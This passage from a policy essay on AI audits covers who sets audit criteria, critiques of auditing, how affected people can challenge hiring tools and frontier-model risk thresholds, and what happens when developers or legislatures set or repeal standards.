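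Manheim and colleagues want an audit standards board to define what auditors must find out, and legislators to decide what is allowed. A company doesn't "fail" a financial audit because the auditor reports that it owes more than it owns. Similarly, an AI auditor could report that a model helps people plan attacks, and leave it to a legislature to decide whether the developer may release it. But Manheim and colleagues also say that an audit must be able to record failure, even if the developer has since fixed the problem. Otherwise, developers could use audits as free debugging.

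The proposal provides strong expertise and a voice for those affected, but its democratic authority is less certain. Manheim and colleagues expect developers, auditors and public authorities to set up the board together, with industry taking part in its work. They admit that a board alone would not prevent industry from capturing the rules. A legislature could help by authorizing the board, fixing the balance of its members and keeping the power to overrule it. A Tech Policy Press article also calls on policymakers to set minimum credentials for auditors, which would give the board competent people to rely on.

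### Whether audits suit the purpose

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, questioned auditing as a whole in 2023, arguing that audits had spread before anyone had agreed which harms auditors should look for. It points out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to audit for "systemic risks", a phrase broad enough to let an auditor concentrate on the problems that least threaten the company. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse to fit any simple template.

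The institute is also skeptical of proposals to include affected communities. Participation doesn't give them democratic control, because the company can listen to people and then do as it likes. Participation can also leave unpaid residents and underfunded researchers to find problems that the company should have prevented. Being audited can make the product look acceptable and weaken demands for stricter laws.

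This criticism is strongest where the criterion is vague. AI Now contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithm. The inspectors checked whether the company had violated a clearly defined standard. A bias auditor who tests a specific claim under the Fair Housing Act comes close to doing the same, but an auditor of a safety framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" has no such standard to apply.

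But no choice of criterion resolves the institute's deeper objection that an audit assesses how well a system performs, not whether anyone should have built it. An auditor can find that a developer kept all its safety promises without considering whether the public wants models that could automate AI research. Whether to build such models is a decision for a legislature, and a clean audit report should not count as evidence either way.

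### A rejected applicant and a worried resident

Two examples show how much people's ability to dispute the criteria varies in practice. One woman applied for a job in New York City and was rejected after software screened her résumé. A man in California fears that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon, and he thinks one developer's capability threshold is too lax.

| Test | Rejected applicant | Worried resident |
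|---|---|---|
| Notice | The city requires notice of covered tools, but many employers publish none | He can read the developer's safety framework |
| Standing | She can sue under discrimination law | Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 |
| Reasons | The employer must justify the tool if she proves a disparity | The developer must publish a justification for material changes, but need not answer him |
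| Neutral forum | A court | None that he can go to himself |
| Remedy | A court can stop the practice and award back pay | He can't get the threshold changed |

The applicant's main problem is the first test, because if she does not know about the software, she has no reason to ask for the data that would prove her case. Her position improves once anyone with the same complaint finds out. Derek Mobley sued Workday without knowing exactly how its software had treated him, and thousands of other applicants later joined the case. Even if she wins, she can collect punitive damages or damages for emotional harm under Title VII only if the discrimination was intentional.

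A job applicant can challenge an employer's screening tool more easily than the criteria used to audit it. A court can decide that the tool is unlawful, whatever an auditor said about it. But if she thinks the city's formula for bias audits is inadequate, she has to persuade the responsible department or the city council to change it.

The resident, by contrast, knows the criterion but has no way to challenge it. A lawsuit over the danger itself would probably fail in federal court, because judges require a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people who feared government surveillance could not sue because the harm was not "certainly impending". A catastrophe that has a small chance of affecting millions of people may not meet that standard for any one of them until it happens.

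Waiting for an injury makes sense for a hiring tool, because a court can compensate the applicant. It makes much less sense for a biological attack, so people at risk need a way to dispute the criterion in advance. A state could let residents, or organizations that represent them, petition a regulator to review a developer's threshold. It could require the regulator to answer in writing within 90 days and allow an appeal to a court if the regulator ignored the evidence. The developer's decision would then no longer be final, though residents could not set the threshold themselves.

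Such a procedure would work only if petitioners had evidence. The Digital Services Act is a partial model, since it lets approved independent researchers request data from the largest platforms. A similar right for frontier models would need tighter security, because some of the most useful test results could also help an attacker.

### A developer stricter than the law

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a developer has promised to add them at 2 points. If its new model raises the chance by 5 points and the developer releases it without the safeguards, the developer has broken its promise but not that law.

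Under the broad argument against self-written rules, only an audit against the legal standard would have authority, even when the developer's own threshold is stricter. That result is perverse, because the stricter threshold protects the public better. The narrower argument is only that a developer should not have the final say on the risk it imposes. It allows the stricter threshold, because a developer that accepts less risk than the law allows leaves that decision with the public.

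The stricter threshold can still harm people. If the safeguards block harmless questions, a vaccine researcher may lose weeks of work and have nowhere to appeal. The developer can also loosen the threshold whenever it likes, as long as it stays within the law. If breaking a voluntary promise is itself a legal violation, as it can be under SB 53, the developer's safest legal course is to promise only what the law requires. A legislature could reduce that temptation by requiring developers to give public notice before they weaken a threshold. An auditor should report the two results separately, so readers can see that the developer met the legal standard but missed its own.

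### A legislature that repeals a protection

Suppose a state has required lenders to search for less discriminatory versions of their models. A newly elected legislature holds hearings and repeals the requirement, much as Colorado replaced its broader AI law before that law took effect. Borrowers lose a right they could have enforced, and some will pay more for a loan or be denied one.

If enactment by an elected legislature made the requirement legitimate, it also makes the repeal legitimate. Opponents can argue that the legislature gave poor reasons, ignored the borrowers who would suffer, or violated the constitution, but they can't argue that it had no right to decide. The legislature's legitimacy is unchanged, but borrowers are much less able to bring a challenge because they have lost the rule on which they could have based a claim.

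An auditor who kept reporting violations of the repealed requirement to search for alternatives would be substituting their own judgment for the legislature's. But the auditor may still measure the disparity and list the alternatives the lender tested, if the client agrees or the auditor works independently. The auditor should state in the report that the law no longer requires the search, and name whoever chose to keep it as a criterion. Borrowers could then use the findings to argue for a new law.
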